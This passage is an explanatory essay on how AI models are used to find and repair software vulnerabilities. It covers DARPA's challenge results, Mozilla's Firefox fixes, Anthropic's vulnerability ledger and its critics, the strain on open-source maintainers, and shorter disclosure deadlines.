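Models also make it cheaper to test and repair software, which could cancel out the attackers' advantage. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA reports that the systems found 37% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in the August 2024 semifinals, and 86% in the final. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, the systems in the final found 54 planted flaws across 63 challenges and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost per task was about $152.

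The finalists then worked on software in actual use and had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Mozilla is an example of what an organisation with its own security staff can do. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150, up from the 22 Claude Opus 4.6 had found for an earlier version. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

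Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued that the defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. If he is right, automation will eventually favour defenders, because each repair permanently removes one of the attacker's options. But new code adds more flaws, and defenders have to come close to finding every one. Suppose a program has 100 equally findable flaws, the defender repairs 90 of them, and an attacker independently finds 30. The attacker has about a 98% chance of having found at least one of the 10 left unrepaired.

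So far, finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws, and its public ledger marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that the bottleneck is human capacity to check the findings.

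The security company VulnCheck criticised these results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that part of this criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and notes that the public ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products. A later, more favourable count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed repairs among the 5,087 disclosed flaws, or about 12%. The article also reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 issues internally, which suggests that repair is much faster when a company controls the software and has staff to do the work.

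Volunteers who maintain open-source software often lack the time and staff to check bug reports. Mozilla notes that a plausible but mistaken report is easy to produce with a model and slow for a maintainer to check. Companies can do more of that checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

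Defenders also have less time to fix flaws. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes the argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. From January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing a serious flaw it has reported to a software maker and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90 days for both. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a flaw is less likely to stay secret for 90 days because different models increasingly find the same flaws, and that models can help write fixes. The shorter deadline will protect users only if maintainers can keep up and users install the updates.

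Rescorla judged in July 2026 that attackers had the advantage in cybersecurity and might keep it for some time. The repair figures for open-source software are consistent with that view, though Firefox shows that a well-staffed project can do much better.

Developers also automate the search for jailbreaks, but a classifier still makes mistakes after retraining, whereas a software flaw stays fixed once repaired. Automating defense is therefore likely to bring more lasting gains to hard enforcement than to friction, provided the repairs reach users.
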